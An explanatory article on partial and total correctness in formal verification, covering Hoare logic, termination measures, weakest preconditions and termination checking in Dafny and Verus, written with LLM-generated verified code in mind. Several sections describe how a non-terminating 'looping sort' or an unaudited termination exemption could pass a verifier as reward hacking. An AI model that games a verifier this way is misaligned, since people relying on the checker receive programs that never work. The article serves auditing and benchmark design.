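# Non-termination and partial correctness in verified code

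## Partial and total correctness

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a written description requires. A test checks the program only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input the description allows, and a computer can check each step. These proofs take so much labour to write that only a tiny fraction of software has them. Language models may change this, since they can now write a program and its proof together.

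Verified code consists of a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, and the conditions it must satisfy. The implementation is the program, and the proof is a machine-checkable argument that the program meets the specification. Traditionally people wrote all three. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), people or translation scripts supply the specification, and a language model writes the implementation, the proof, and any helper functions and lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) it needs. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications; Verus, which adds specifications to the language Rust; and Lean, a language for writing both mathematical proofs and programs. Of the tasks that passed quality checks, 82% in Dafny, 44%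 in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of the nine models tested. Those models date from 2025, so the rates probably understate what current ones can do.

Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if the model's answer passed two checks. A script first scanned the answer for known tricks, such as a command that tells the checker to assume something false, and the checker then ran on the finished file. They did not run the program to decide this, though some Lean tasks include hidden unit tests for use afterwards. The score therefore reflects only what the checker proved, which may be partial correctness or the stronger property of total correctness.

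### The Hoare triple

The usual notation for such theorems dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined a program to a condition on its start and a condition on its end. In the modern spelling, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, sets beside the original, a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} c {Q}

Here c is the program, P is the precondition, which must hold for the inputs before the program runs, and Q is the postcondition, which must hold for the result when the program returns. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a true triple because adding one to an x that is at least zero makes it at least one.

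The triple {P} c {Q} means that if P holds before c starts, Q holds when c finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes, which he listed as a deficiency, and he asked readers to understand every triple with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". A triple in Hoare's sense therefore puts no constraint on a run that diverges, meaning one that continues forever without returning.

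Partial correctness, the property that Hoare's triples express, means that if a program starts in a state that meets the precondition and returns, the postcondition holds. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program returns. Manna and Pnueli (1975) used both terms this way in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, which extended Hoare's method to cover termination. "Partial" refers to the missing guarantee that the program returns, not to approximate answers or half-finished programs.

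Hoare's own worked example shows how much this leaves open. It divides x by y, both whole numbers of zero or more, by repeated subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y;  q := 1 + q
```

Hoare proved, with no precondition, that when a program for dividing x by y by repeated subtraction finishes, x = r + y × q and the remainder r is smaller than y. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q rises from 0 to 3, and 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The theorem also permits y = 0. In that case, subtracting zero leaves r at 17, the test 0 ≤ 17 stays true, and q increases forever. The equation 17 = 17 + 0 × q holds at every pass. No remainder can be smaller than zero, so a program can meet this specification when y = 0 only by never returning. The theorem is still true, but Hoare wrote that it "expresses a necessary (but not sufficient) condition" for correctness.

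He did not think the omission very serious in practice. He thought it was worth proving that a program avoids infinite loops, but that for other failures to finish, such as running out of storage or exceeding a time limit, it was probably better to prove "conditional" correctness and let the machine give a warning. That is sensible advice for a program that exhausts its memory, but a loop that uses no additional memory triggers a warning only if somebody has set a time limit.

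### Proving that a program stops

Alan Turing described the standard way to prove termination before Hoare's paper, in a talk called "Checking a large routine", given in Cambridge on 24 June 1949 according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. His example computed the factorial of n using only additions, with one loop inside another. He said that after checking the results, one must also check that the process ends, and that the programmer should help by supplying "a quantity which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Leroy reproduces the text. For the factorial routine Turing offered 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where r and s are the counters of the outer and inner loops and k marks the position within the program. The large multipliers ensure that one step of the outer counter outweighs any rise in the later terms. He added that a well-chosen quantity also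 gives an upper bound on the running time. In Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, which rewrites the program for the modern tool Why3, the decreasing quantity for the outer loop is just n − r.

Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) put the idea in general form and credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Floyd drew programs as flowcharts and attached a logical condition to each arrow. This let him prove results correct, but he warned that the methods up to that point "offer no security against nonterminating loops". To prove termination, he also attached to each arrow a value computed from the program's variables and drawn from a well-ordered set, which is an ordered set with no infinite decreasing sequence. If every step of the program lowers the value, the program must stop.

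Floyd's last example was also division by repeated subtraction, and Leroy reproduces its flowchart. Unlike Hoare, Floyd required y to be greater than zero and tracked the quantity x − q (paired with a second number for the position within the loop). Each pass adds one to q, so x − q falls by one. Because y is at least 1 and x = r + y × q, q never exceeds x, so x − q never drops below zero. This argument fails without the condition on y, so a termination proof has to deal with the case y = 0, which Hoare's proof of the results could ignore.

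The current name for such a quantity is a termination measure: a value that gets smaller at every loop pass or recursive call and cannot do so forever. Programmers usually write it in a "decreases" clause. Dafny's *Termination*, a tutorial page, uses a loop like this one:

```
i := 0;  n := 11
while i < n
    decreases n - i
{ i := i + 5 }
```

At the loop test, i takes the values 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the measure n − i takes the values 11, 6, 1 and −4. At −4 the test i < n is false, so the loop stops after three passes. Dafny allows the measure to go negative on the last pass, provided that the loop does not run again. The proof does not depend on the step being 5. An integer that starts at 11 and falls by at least one each time can stay at zero or above for at most twelve values, so the loop cannot run more than twelve times. If the body were i := i + 0, the measure would stay at 11 and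 the proof would correctly fail.

Some useful programs have no termination proof. Floyd gave the example of a program that searches for proofs of theorems, which nobody can guarantee will stop unless they weaken it, and the Dafny tutorial mentions stream processors, which are meant to run forever. Tool designers therefore have a reason to provide a way around the termination check, as Dafny does.

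### Verifiers, proof assistants and ghost code

Two kinds of tool check the proofs. A verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, turns annotated code into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. According to its reference manual, Dafny uses the solver Z3 through an intermediate system called Boogie. The programmer supplies hints, above all loop invariants (conditions that hold before and after every pass of the loop), and the solver tries to complete the proof. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes the proof, often with some automation, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks the finished proof. According to Bursuc and colleagues, proof and implementation are interleaved in a verifier's source file, whereas in a proof assistant the implementation is a definition and its proof belongs to a separate theorem.

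The compiler turns executable code into a working program and removes ghost code, which consists of the specifications, lemmas and proof steps that the verifier uses. According to Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code*, every function has one of three modes, "spec", "proof" or "exec", and functions in the first two modes are ghost code. Ghost code can use operations that executable code cannot. In Verus' *Ghost code vs. exec code*, the ghost assertion that x / 0 equals x / 0 passes because the solver treats the result as some unspecified integer, but an actual division by zero in executable code fails verification. The compiler also rejects any attempt to carry a ghost value into executable code.

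Non-termination does different harm in ghost code than in executable code. A ghost definition that recurses forever can make the logic unsound, so that false statements become provable. If executable code diverges, the program hangs but the logic is unaffected. A tool can therefore require termination for ghost code and be less strict about executable code.

### A sort that never returns

Suppose a function must take a finite list of whole numbers and return a sorted copy. The precondition is empty, since any finite list will do. The postcondition requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned the empty list would satisfy the specification.

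One implementation is an ordinary insertion sort. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. Its proof needs invariants about which part of the list is already in order and which numbers have moved, and getting those right is most of the work. Another implementation enters a loop before it reaches its return statement. The loop's condition is always true and its body is empty, so the function never returns, whatever list it is given.

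One can validly prove that every list the looping version returns is a sorted copy of its input. This establishes partial correctness with respect to the full specification, but the result is vacuous, meaning it is true only because the function does not return for any input. The same loop would also be partially correct against a specification that asked for descending order. A proof of total correctness fails because the loop changes nothing from one pass to the next, so no measure decreases.

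The looping sort has a different problem from a bad specification, which is the usual warning about verified code. The getting-started guide to Dafny notes that Dafny's proofs show only that code matches its annotations, and assume the annotations are right. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. A stronger postcondition would fix a weak specification but not the looping sort, because a postcondition constrains only the results that a function returns.

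If a checker prints only "verified", someone reading the log cannot tell whether it proved partial or total correctness. A checker for partial correctness prints that word for both the insertion sort and the empty loop. A person who ran the looping sort would notice the problem within seconds, but an automated process that trains or selects programs by whether the checker accepts them may never run them, and the empty loop is far easier to write and to prove than a real sort. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns the score of a training or search process without doing the intended task, and the looping sort would be a very easy way to do that. Whether the danger is more than theoretical depends on which verifiers and proof assistants accept such a function, under what settings, and whether language models have been seen to write one.

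## What can be proved about a program that never returns

The looping sort from the previous section passes a partial-correctness check because an endless loop satisfies every postcondition. Hoare's own rules are enough to prove this. His rule for loops uses an invariant P:

```
from      {P ∧ B} c {P}
conclude  {P} while B do c {P ∧ ¬B}
```

B is the loop's test, c is its body, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The premise is that if P and B hold before a single pass through the body, P holds afterwards. The conclusion is that if P holds at the start and the loop finishes, P still holds, and B is false because otherwise the loop would have continued. The rule doesn't limit the number of passes.

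The simplest endless loop is `while true do skip`, where `skip` does nothing. Its invariant can be the condition "true", which holds in every state (a state assigns a value to each of the program's variables).

1. {true} skip {true}, because skip changes nothing.
2. {true ∧ true} skip {true}, because "true ∧ true" is the same condition as "true". This is the premise of the loop rule, with both P and B equal to true.
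3. {true} while true do skip {true ∧ ¬true}, by the loop rule.
4. {true} while true do skip {false}, because no state satisfies "true ∧ ¬true".
5. {true} while true do skip {Q}, for any Q, because false implies everything.

If Q is "the output is a sorted copy of the input", step 5 is the correctness proof of the looping sort.

Step 4 is correct even though no state satisfies "false". *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare Logic*, a set of lecture notes from UT Austin, explains that {true} c {false} is valid if and only if c does not terminate. If c never returns, there is no final state in which "false" could fail to hold. Conversely, if the triple is valid, c cannot return, because its final state would have to satisfy "false". A verifier is therefore correct to accept "false" as the postcondition of an endless loop.

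The loop does not have to be empty. Every body that runs without an error preserves "true", so the same steps work for a loop that sorts, counts and copies on every pass but has no exit. The test does not have to be constant either. This program looks for an exact square root of n:

```
x := 0
while x × x ≠ n do x := x + 1
```

With "true" as the invariant, the loop rule gives ¬(x × x ≠ n) at the exit, which is x × x = n. The program is therefore partially correct. It returns 4 when n is 16, but if integers have unlimited size, it runs forever when n is 15. The proof doesn't depend on the loop body, so it still works if someone replaces x + 1 with x + 0, even though the program then returns only when n is 0.

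### Weakest preconditions, with and without termination

In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) turned Hoare's triples from statements to prove into something one can calculate, and made termination a requirement. He defined the weakest precondition of a program S for a postcondition Q, written wp(S, Q), as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to return in a state satisfying Q. It is the weakest because any other precondition that guarantees the same outcome implies it.

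The counterpart for partial correctness is the weakest liberal precondition, wlp(S, Q). It holds in the starting states from which S either returns in a state satisfying Q or never returns. A triple {P} S {Q} is partially correct when P implies wlp(S, Q) and totally correct when P implies wp(S, Q). One equation connects the two:

wp(S, Q) = wlp(S, Q) ∧ wp(S, true)

Every state satisfies "true", so wp(S, true) is the condition under which S is certain to return. *Efficient weakest preconditions* (Leino, 2004) states the equation, citing a 1976 book by Dijkstra, and uses it to make the formulas sent to an automatic prover easier to handle. Programs in Leino's small language can fail an assertion but cannot run forever, so wp(S, true) only has to rule out errors. In a language with loops that can run forever, it has to rule out both errors and divergence.

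*Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter from RWTH Aachen University, gives the rule for loops. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* defines a function Φ that turns one condition into another:

Φ(X) = (¬B ∧ Q) ∨ (B ∧ wp(c, X))

A state satisfies Φ(X) if the loop stops there with Q true, or if one more pass leads to a state satisfying X. A condition that Φ leaves unchanged is a fixed point. The loop's wp is the least fixed point, the one that the fewest states satisfy. Its wlp is the greatest fixed point of the same function, with the body's wlp in place of its wp.

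In the endless loop, B is true and the body is skip, so the function becomes:

Φ(X) = (false ∧ Q) ∨ (true ∧ X) = X

For the endless loop `while true do skip`, the weakest precondition (wp) is the least fixed point of the identity function on conditions, and the weakest liberal precondition (wlp) is the greatest. Every condition is a fixed point of this function, the least being "false" and the greatest "true", so wp = false and wlp = true for every postcondition Q. The loop therefore meets its specification from no starting state under total correctness, and from every starting state under partial correctness.

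The difference comes from how the two fixed points are calculated. For wp, one starts from "false" and applies Φ repeatedly. After n rounds, the condition holds in the states from which the loop finishes correctly in fewer than n passes. For wlp, one starts from "true", and each round removes the states from which the loop finishes with a wrong result. Only a finished run can add a state to wp or remove one from wlp, and the endless loop has no finished runs.

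The chapter's other example is the loop `while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 1` with the postcondition x = 0. Its wlp is "true", since x is always 0 when the loop stops. For wp, the successive rounds give "false", then x = 0, then x = 0 or 1, then x = 0, 1 or 2, and in the limit x can be any natural number. Starting from −1, the loop moves to −2, −3 and so on, and never returns. For integer x, the equation gives:

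| Program S | Postcondition Q | wlp(S, Q) | wp(S, true) | wp(S, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x := x + 1 | x ≥ 1 | x ≥ 0 | true | x ≥ 0 |
| while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 1 | x = 0 | true | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| while true do skip | any | true | false | false |

The two transformers agree on every program without loops, according to the chapter, so they can differ only on programs with loops (or recursion, which the chapter's language lacks).

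Dijkstra also required that wp(S, false) = false for every program S. He called this the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", because no state satisfies false and so no program can return in one that does. An endless loop breaks the law for wlp, since its wlp(S, false) is true. For a deterministic program, wlp(S, false) holds in exactly the states from which the program diverges.

### The premise that an endless loop fails

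Dijkstra's theorem for loops adds a termination measure t, which he called the variant function. It is an integer calculated from the program's variables. In Hoare's notation, with each triple now meaning total correctness, the theorem looks like this:

```
from      {P ∧ B} c {P}
and       P ∧ B implies t ≥ 0
and       {P ∧ B ∧ t = t0} c {t < t0}
conclude  {P} while B do c {P ∧ ¬B}
```

Here t0 is the value of t before the pass, so the third premise means that every pass lowers t. The University of Scranton's course notes for *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* divide the proof into a five-item checklist. The first three items establish partial correctness, and the last two establish that the loop stops.

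With "true" as its invariant, the endless loop satisfies the first premise, and t = 0 satisfies the second. The third premise fails for every choice of t, because t depends only on the variables and skip changes none of them. Changing the invariant does not help, because the third premise can hold only if no state satisfies P ∧ B. Since B is always true, P would have to be "false". The theorem would then apply to no starting state, which agrees with the calculation that wp is "false".

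Dijkstra's example of a loop that passes finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive whole numbers X and Y. In ordinary notation it is:

```
x := X;  y := Y
while x ≠ y do
    if x > y then x := x - y else y := y - x
```

The invariant is that x and y are both positive and have the same gcd as X and Y. Subtracting the smaller number from the larger preserves this, so the first premise holds. Dijkstra's measure is t = x + y, which is never negative. Each pass subtracts a positive number from x or y, so t falls by at least 1 and the third premise holds. When the loop stops, x = y, and the gcd of a number and itself is that number, so x is the gcd of X and Y. For X = 12 and Y = 8, the pair (x, y) goes through (12, 8), (4, 8) and (4, 4), and t goes through 20, 12 and 8.

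As in Floyd's proof about division, t falls only because the number subtracted is never zero.

Dijkstra thought that designing a loop takes "the invention" of an invariant and a variant function. An endless loop can be proved partially correct without inventing either, because its invariant is "true" and partial correctness does not require a variant function.

A programmer can also prove termination separately. Another of Dijkstra's theorems needs only the first premise. The loop is then totally correct from every state that satisfies both P and wp(loop, true), so an existing proof of partial correctness can be reused if someone proves termination later. For the endless loop, wp(loop, true) is "false", so the theorem doesn't establish total correctness from any state.

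### What a caller can prove after the call

A verifier normally checks each function separately. At a call, it does not examine the body of the function being called. It checks that the precondition holds and then treats the postcondition as a known fact. Leino's language has a statement for each of these steps, and their rules are:

wp(assert E, Q) = E ∧ Q

wp(assume E, Q) = E ⇒ Q

The arrow ⇒ means "implies". An assert adds something to prove, and an assume adds a fact the proof can use. A call amounts to asserting the function's precondition, discarding the old values of whatever the function may change, and assuming its postcondition.

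Suppose a function called hang() has the endless loop as its body and "false" as its postcondition. Under partial correctness, a verifier rightly accepts it. Another function then contains these lines:

```
hang()
assert 1 = 2
```

The verifier has to prove false ⇒ (1 = 2 ∧ Q), where Q is whatever the rest of the function requires. The formula is true because its left side is false, so the assertion passes, and so does any postcondition that the calling function declares. This applies only to code after the call. If the assertion comes before the call, the verifier has to prove 1 = 2 without assuming false, and it rejects the program.

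The effect is harder to notice when the call sits in one branch:

```
if y = 0 then hang()
... code that divides x by y ...
```

If R is what the rest of the function requires, the verifier has to prove (y = 0 ⇒ (false ⇒ R)) ∧ (y ≠ 0 ⇒ R). The first half is true whatever R is, which leaves y ≠ 0 ⇒ R. The verifier therefore checks the remaining code as though the function had the precondition y ≠ 0. Because the function doesn't declare this precondition, callers never have to show that y is not zero. In the same way, a sort could pass verification by returning lists of one element or none and calling hang() on anything longer. Running it only on lists of one element or none would not reveal the problem.

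This reasoning is sound for executable code. The assertion 1 = 2 is a claim about the states the program reaches after the call, and it reaches none. Any function the verifier accepts this way returns only correct results, if it returns at all. The argument requires that the call stay in the running program and never return, so a compiler that deletes the endless loop would break it.

### Why lemmas have to terminate

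Compilers always delete ghost code, so a ghost call cannot protect the code after it by hanging. Consider this lemma:

```
lemma absurd()
    ensures false
{ absurd() }
```

The word "ensures" introduces the postcondition. If the verifier treated the inner call to absurd() like any other call, it would assume "false" after the call, which is what the lemma has to establish. Without a termination check, the verifier would accept the lemma. A sorting function could then call absurd() and return its input unchanged, and the verifier would accept the output as sorted. The compiler would delete the call, and the program would return an unsorted list. This would violate partial correctness, because the program returns a wrong result.

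The functions hang() and absurd() have the same postcondition, but only hang() is still there when the program runs.

A recursive lemma with a measure is ordinary mathematical induction. To prove that 0 + 1 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2, a lemma can call itself on n − 1 whenever n is above 0 and use that result to prove the case for n. The measure is n, which decreases with each call, so each case depends on a smaller one, down to 0. The proof of absurd() depends on itself, which is circular, and a tool detects this from the missing measure.

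A non-terminating definition can make the logic inconsistent. Consider f(x) = f(x) + 1 over the integers. As executable code, it is useless but harmless, because a call to f(3) calls f(3) again and never returns a value. As a definition inside the logic, it leads to a contradiction. A mathematical function has a value for every argument, so f(0) is some integer, and the definition gives f(0) = f(0) + 1. Subtracting f(0) gives 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved. The contradiction arises because no integer satisfies the equation. An unknown value alone does not cause one, as with the unspecified result of x / 0 in Verus ghost code.

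*Why can't we reason about general recursion?* (Bradley, 2025) started a discussion among Lean users in which this point came up. Kyle Miller answered with a true-or-false version of the same definition, bad(b) = not bad(b). If bad(true) is true, the equation makes it false, and if it is false, the equation makes it true. Miller added the equation to Lean as an axiom and proved "False" from it in a few lines.

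The problem is harder to see in another definition from the same thread. It is based on a well-known puzzle: halve a number if it is even, replace it by 3n + 1 if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1.

```
steps(n) = 0                     if n = 1
steps(n) = 1 + steps(next(n))    otherwise
```

From 10, the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so steps(10) is 6. Nobody has proved that every positive number reaches 1. The number 0 never does, because half of 0 is 0. The definition therefore gives steps(0) = 1 + steps(0), which is f(x) = f(x) + 1 again. The participants avoided the contradiction by letting the function return either a number or a special value, "none". Adding 1 to "none" gives "none", so the equation now has a solution. One of them proved that steps(0) is "none", and running steps(0) overflowed the stack.

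Some definitions that never terminate are harmless. The equation g(n) = g(n + 1) holds for any constant function, so adding it to the logic causes no contradiction. In general, a tool cannot distinguish the harmless equations from the contradictory ones. A recursive definition with a measure is always safe, because the values at smaller measures determine the next value, so exactly one function satisfies the definition. Requiring a measure rules out all the contradictory definitions, but also some harmless ones. The requirement must also cover any program function named in a specification, since the logic then treats it as a mathematical function too.

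### Undecidability

A verifier can prove that some programs terminate, even though no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts (Turing's halting problem). The programmer proposes a measure, or the tool guesses one, and the tool tries to prove that the measure falls. If the attempt fails, the tool rejects the program, though the program may still terminate.

Some programs that terminate will therefore fail the check. Bradley's question included a function that returns n if n is even and otherwise calls itself on n + 1. It stops after at most one further call, but its argument increases, so n does not work as a measure. The remainder of n divided by 2 works, because it falls from 1 to 0. A programmer who could not think of that measure would be unable to prove a correct program this way. For the 3n + 1 function on positive numbers, nobody has found a measure,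 so a tool that requires one has to reject the function even if it always returns.

The objection applies equally to partial correctness. By the argument in the UT Austin notes, the triple {x = 5} c {false} is valid exactly when c diverges from every state in which x is 5, so an algorithm that could decide every such triple could also decide halting. Verifiers work without such an algorithm because programmers supply loop invariants, and a measure is another hint of the same sort. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* explains that nobody can fully automate reasoning about a loop's fixed points, because that would contradict both the halting problem and Rice's theorem, a more general result about what algorithms can determine about programs. Undecidability is therefore a poor reason to check results and skip termination. Better reasons are that measures take work to find and that some programs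 are meant to run forever.

Dijkstra remarked that one can always change a program so that its termination condition becomes decidable. One way is to add a counter that stops the loop after, say, a million passes and reports failure. The number of passes remaining is a termination measure. But the specification has to allow the failure report, and a program that always reports failure would meet it.

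### Safety, liveness and proofs of divergence

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to refute it. Partial correctness is a safety property because a violation is a run that ends with a wrong result. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and termination is the standard example. No finite run can refute termination, because a program that has run for an hour might return in the next second. Total correctness combines partial correctness with termination, just as wp combines wlp with the condition for returning.

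Testing is a weak way to establish that a program hangs. *Non-termination Proving at Scale* (Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn, 2024) describes a test that does give a definite answer: if a loop returns to an earlier state, it can repeat forever. This catches `while true do skip` after one pass. With unlimited integers, it misses Hoare's division program with y = 0, since q increases on every pass and no state repeats. A time limit also gives a definite answer, but only about whether the program returns within, say, ten seconds. That is a safety property, and a proof of termination does not establish it.

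A partial-correctness proof can show that a function never returns, which testing cannot. The triple {P} c {false} holds exactly when c never returns from a state satisfying P, so an auditor could replace a suspicious function's postcondition with "false" and run the verifier again. If the proof succeeds and the precondition is not contradictory, the function never returns for any allowed input. This method misses functions that hang on only some inputs, such as a sorting function that returns only for short lists.

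Raad and colleagues developed a logic for that harder case, called UNTer. Its statement [p] c [∞] means that every state satisfying p has at least one run of c that never ends. The rule for loops is:

```
from      [p ∧ B] c [p ∧ B]
conclude  [p ∧ B] while B do c [∞]
```

The premise means that from every state satisfying p ∧ B, the body can reach a state that also satisfies it, so the loop can always make one more pass. For the endless loop, p is "true". For Hoare's division, p can be "y = 0", because the body then leaves the test true. The rule therefore proves that division by zero diverges, which testing for a repeated state could not show.

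Raad and colleagues show that the rule is unsound if its premise is read as in earlier logics for finding bugs, where every state satisfying the second condition is reachable from some state satisfying the first. For example, the loop `while x > 0 do x := x − 1` always stops. But every positive x is reachable from x + 1, which is also positive, so the premise would hold and the rule would "prove" that the loop diverges. Under the correct reading the premise fails, because the body takes x = 1 to 0.

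Pulse∞, an automatic tool built on this logic, has analysed large C and C++ libraries that nobody had formally verified. It analysed OpenSSL, which has about 804,000 lines, in under two minutes and found four previously unknown divergence bugs. One was a loop that could go on reading data without limit, and a senior OpenSSL developer agreed that the code should cap the amount. The libxml2 developers replied that the branches reported in their library might be unreachable, so a correct proof that a piece of code diverges does not always mean that a user can trigger the hang. On a standard set of small test programs, Pulse∞ raised no false alarms but missed some bugs that a rival tool found, so a program may still diverge when Pulse∞ reports nothing.

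Unintended endless loops are also a practical problem in ordinary software. Raad and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws by hand and found 916 caused by non-termination between 2000 and 2022, including 4 in 2000 and 28 in 2022. They caution that they may have missed some and that there was more code in 2022 than in 2000.

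## Termination checking in Dafny, Verus and similar verifiers

Dafny and Verus both require a termination proof for ghost code, because a circular lemma or definition there would make false statements provable. By default, both now also check that loops and recursion in executable code terminate, but programmers can turn this check off. Dafny then requires every method that calls an exempt one to be marked exempt too, whereas in Verus nothing in the caller's code shows that the function it calls might not return.

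Most of the evidence is documentation and short programs that anyone can run. These are good evidence of what a verifier accepts, but only for a particular version, and the developers of at least two tools have changed the default.

### Dafny's default check

Dafny checks termination even if the programmer writes nothing about it. According to Dafny's reference manual, the tool works out which functions and methods can call each other, and for every call that could be recursive, it has to prove that the callee's measure is smaller than the caller's. If the programmer leaves out the decreases clause, which states the measure, Dafny usually guesses one, normally the function's arguments in the order given. The factorial function in the Dafny tutorial, which calls itself on n − 1, passes without any annotation.

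A measure can be a list of values. Dafny compares two lists as a dictionary orders words: the first entries decide, and later entries count only if the earlier ones are equal. This is a lexicographic order. In this example, adapted from the manual, two methods call each other:

```
method Ping(x: nat)
  decreases x, 1
{ Pong(x); }

method Pong(x: nat)
  decreases x, 0
{ if x != 0 { Ping(x - 1); } }
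```

The measure x alone would fail, because Ping(x) calls Pong(x) without changing x. With the second entry, a run that starts at Ping(2) has the measures (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), each smaller than the one before. In 1949, Turing used large multipliers to encode the same kind of ordering in a single number.

Dafny also adds an invisible last entry, ⊤, to each measure, and ⊤ is greater than any value a program can produce. This helps when an inner computation starts from a number that can't be bounded in advance. Suppose Outer(x) picks an arbitrary y and calls Inner(x, y), which counts y down to zero and then calls Outer(x − 1). If Outer(2) picks 1,000, the measures are (2, ⊤), (2, 1000, ⊤), (2, 999, ⊤) and so on down to (2, 0, ⊤), and then (1, ⊤). Dafny proves that this program terminates, and it needs no decreases clauses to do so. The proof shows that every run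 stops but gives no limit on how long a run takes, because y can be arbitrarily large.

Dafny puts two more entries at the front of the list, the module's position in the import order and the method's position in its module's call graph. A call to a lower-level method therefore counts as a decrease automatically, and only recursive calls need a separate termination argument.

A termination proof can require a stronger precondition. In 2010, Rustan Leino, Dafny's designer, wrote a competition solution that searches a linked list for the first zero. If the last node pointed back to an earlier one and no node held a zero, the search would never end. Leino gave each node a ghost sequence of the elements from that node onwards, and the precondition requires the sequence to match the nodes. Every sequence in Dafny is finite, so the list can't loop back on itself. The number of elements left to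 visit therefore falls at each step, which proves that the search terminates.

Dafny exempts one kind of endless recursion from its termination check. Its streams are lists that may be infinite, and the function Up(n) returns a stream of n followed by Up(n + 1). Dafny accepts this because the recursive call sits directly inside the operation that adds an element, so each element takes a finite amount of work. A function that returns only the multiples of five calls itself at 6, 7, 8 and 9 without adding an element, so those calls need a measure that decreases. The manual uses 4 − (n − 1) mod 5, which falls from 4 at n = 6 to 0 at n = 10. The looping sort can't use this exemption because it returns a finite sequence, not a stream.

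### Marking a method with "decreases *"

Loops and compiled methods can carry the clause `decreases *`, which makes Dafny skip the proof of termination. With it, the looping sort looks like this:

```
ghost predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(s)
  decreases *
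{
  r := [];
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The postcondition is the full specification of sorting. The method satisfies it because no run gets past the loop, so the verifier can assume "false" there. A method that calls Sort has to carry the mark as well:

```
method Client(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  decreases *
{
  r := Sort(s);
}
```

Client has no loop or recursion, but it calls a marked method. The manual requires any method that contains a marked loop or calls a marked method to carry the mark itself, so Dafny rejects Client without its last clause. The same rule applies to any method that calls Client, and so on up to the method that starts the program.

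Functions and ghost methods, including lemmas, can't have the mark, so a programmer can't use it to get the circular lemma absurd() past the check.

The `decreases *` mark is part of the method's header, next to the precondition and postcondition. This matters when one party writes the specification and another writes the body, as in vericoding. If the header is fixed and lacks the mark, the body can't contain a marked loop or call a helper method that contains one. This protection is lost if the implementer may rewrite the header, or if the checking script compares only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses.

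Dafny lets a programmer define a mathematical function and attach a method as its faster implementation. The manual does this for the Fibonacci numbers, with a simple recursive definition and a loop that computes the same value. The attached method inherits the function's `decreases` clause. A function can't be marked `decreases *`, which would allow non-termination, so the method can't be either, and its loops have to terminate.

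The mark's main weakness is that it is all or nothing. A program that searches for proofs may legitimately need it, but once the header has the mark, Dafny would also accept an empty endless loop in place of the search. Hoare's division program, which hangs only when y = 0, would carry the same mark as a program that never returns, unless the programmer adds a precondition excluding zero.

### Recursion between Dafny modules

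Dafny has a second way to relax the check, and callers can't see this one. It concerns traits, which are sets of method declarations that classes implement. The following program has the same structure as an example on a question-and-answer page from Dafny:

```
module Library {
  trait {:termination false} Task {
    method run()
  }
  class Runner {
    static method start(t: Task) { t.run(); }
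  }
}

module User {
  import opened Library
  class Again extends Task {
    method run() { Runner.start(this); }
  }
}
```

In class Again, run() calls start, which calls run() on the same object, and so on forever. The program has no loop and no `decreases *`, and Dafny can verify it.

The reason is the module entry at the front of each measure. User imports Library, so the call from run to start goes to a lower module and counts as a decrease. start then calls the trait's method, and nothing in Library shows that the implementation will be in User.

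Dafny's developers designed decreases clauses before the language had traits. When they added traits, they closed the resulting gap in termination checking by forbidding a class to extend a trait from another module. This also prevented users from extending traits in a library, which is useful, so the developers provided two attributes that bypass the ban, `{:termination false}` on the trait and `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination` on the class that extends it. They recommend the class attribute because it makes each user of the library opt in knowingly. Neither attribute appears on the methods that call run().

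The developers call this gap an unsoundness, whereas the manual states that `decreases *` can't cause an unsound proof. The difference makes sense if the gap also affects ghost code. If `run` and `start` were lemmas with the postcondition `false`, each would prove `false` by calling the other, which is the same circular proof as in `absurd()` but across two modules.

### Finding the exemptions in a Dafny program

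The command `dafny audit` reports the places in a program that weaken what its verification establishes. According to the manual, it lists every method marked `decreases *`, because non-termination ought to be intentional. The manual describes the command as still under development. A method containing a loop marked `decreases *` must be marked too, so the list also covers such loops.

The manual's list of what the command reports doesn't include `{:termination false}` or `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination`. A program like the one with Library and User could therefore pass an audit without a termination finding, so a reviewer should search for both names separately. The list does include declarations marked `{:verify false}`, which makes Dafny skip their verification. It includes methods written in another language only if they have a precondition or postcondition, so a foreign method with neither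 can hang without appearing in the report. Such a method gives its callers no facts to use, so it can't help an incorrect sort verify, but it can make a correct one hang.

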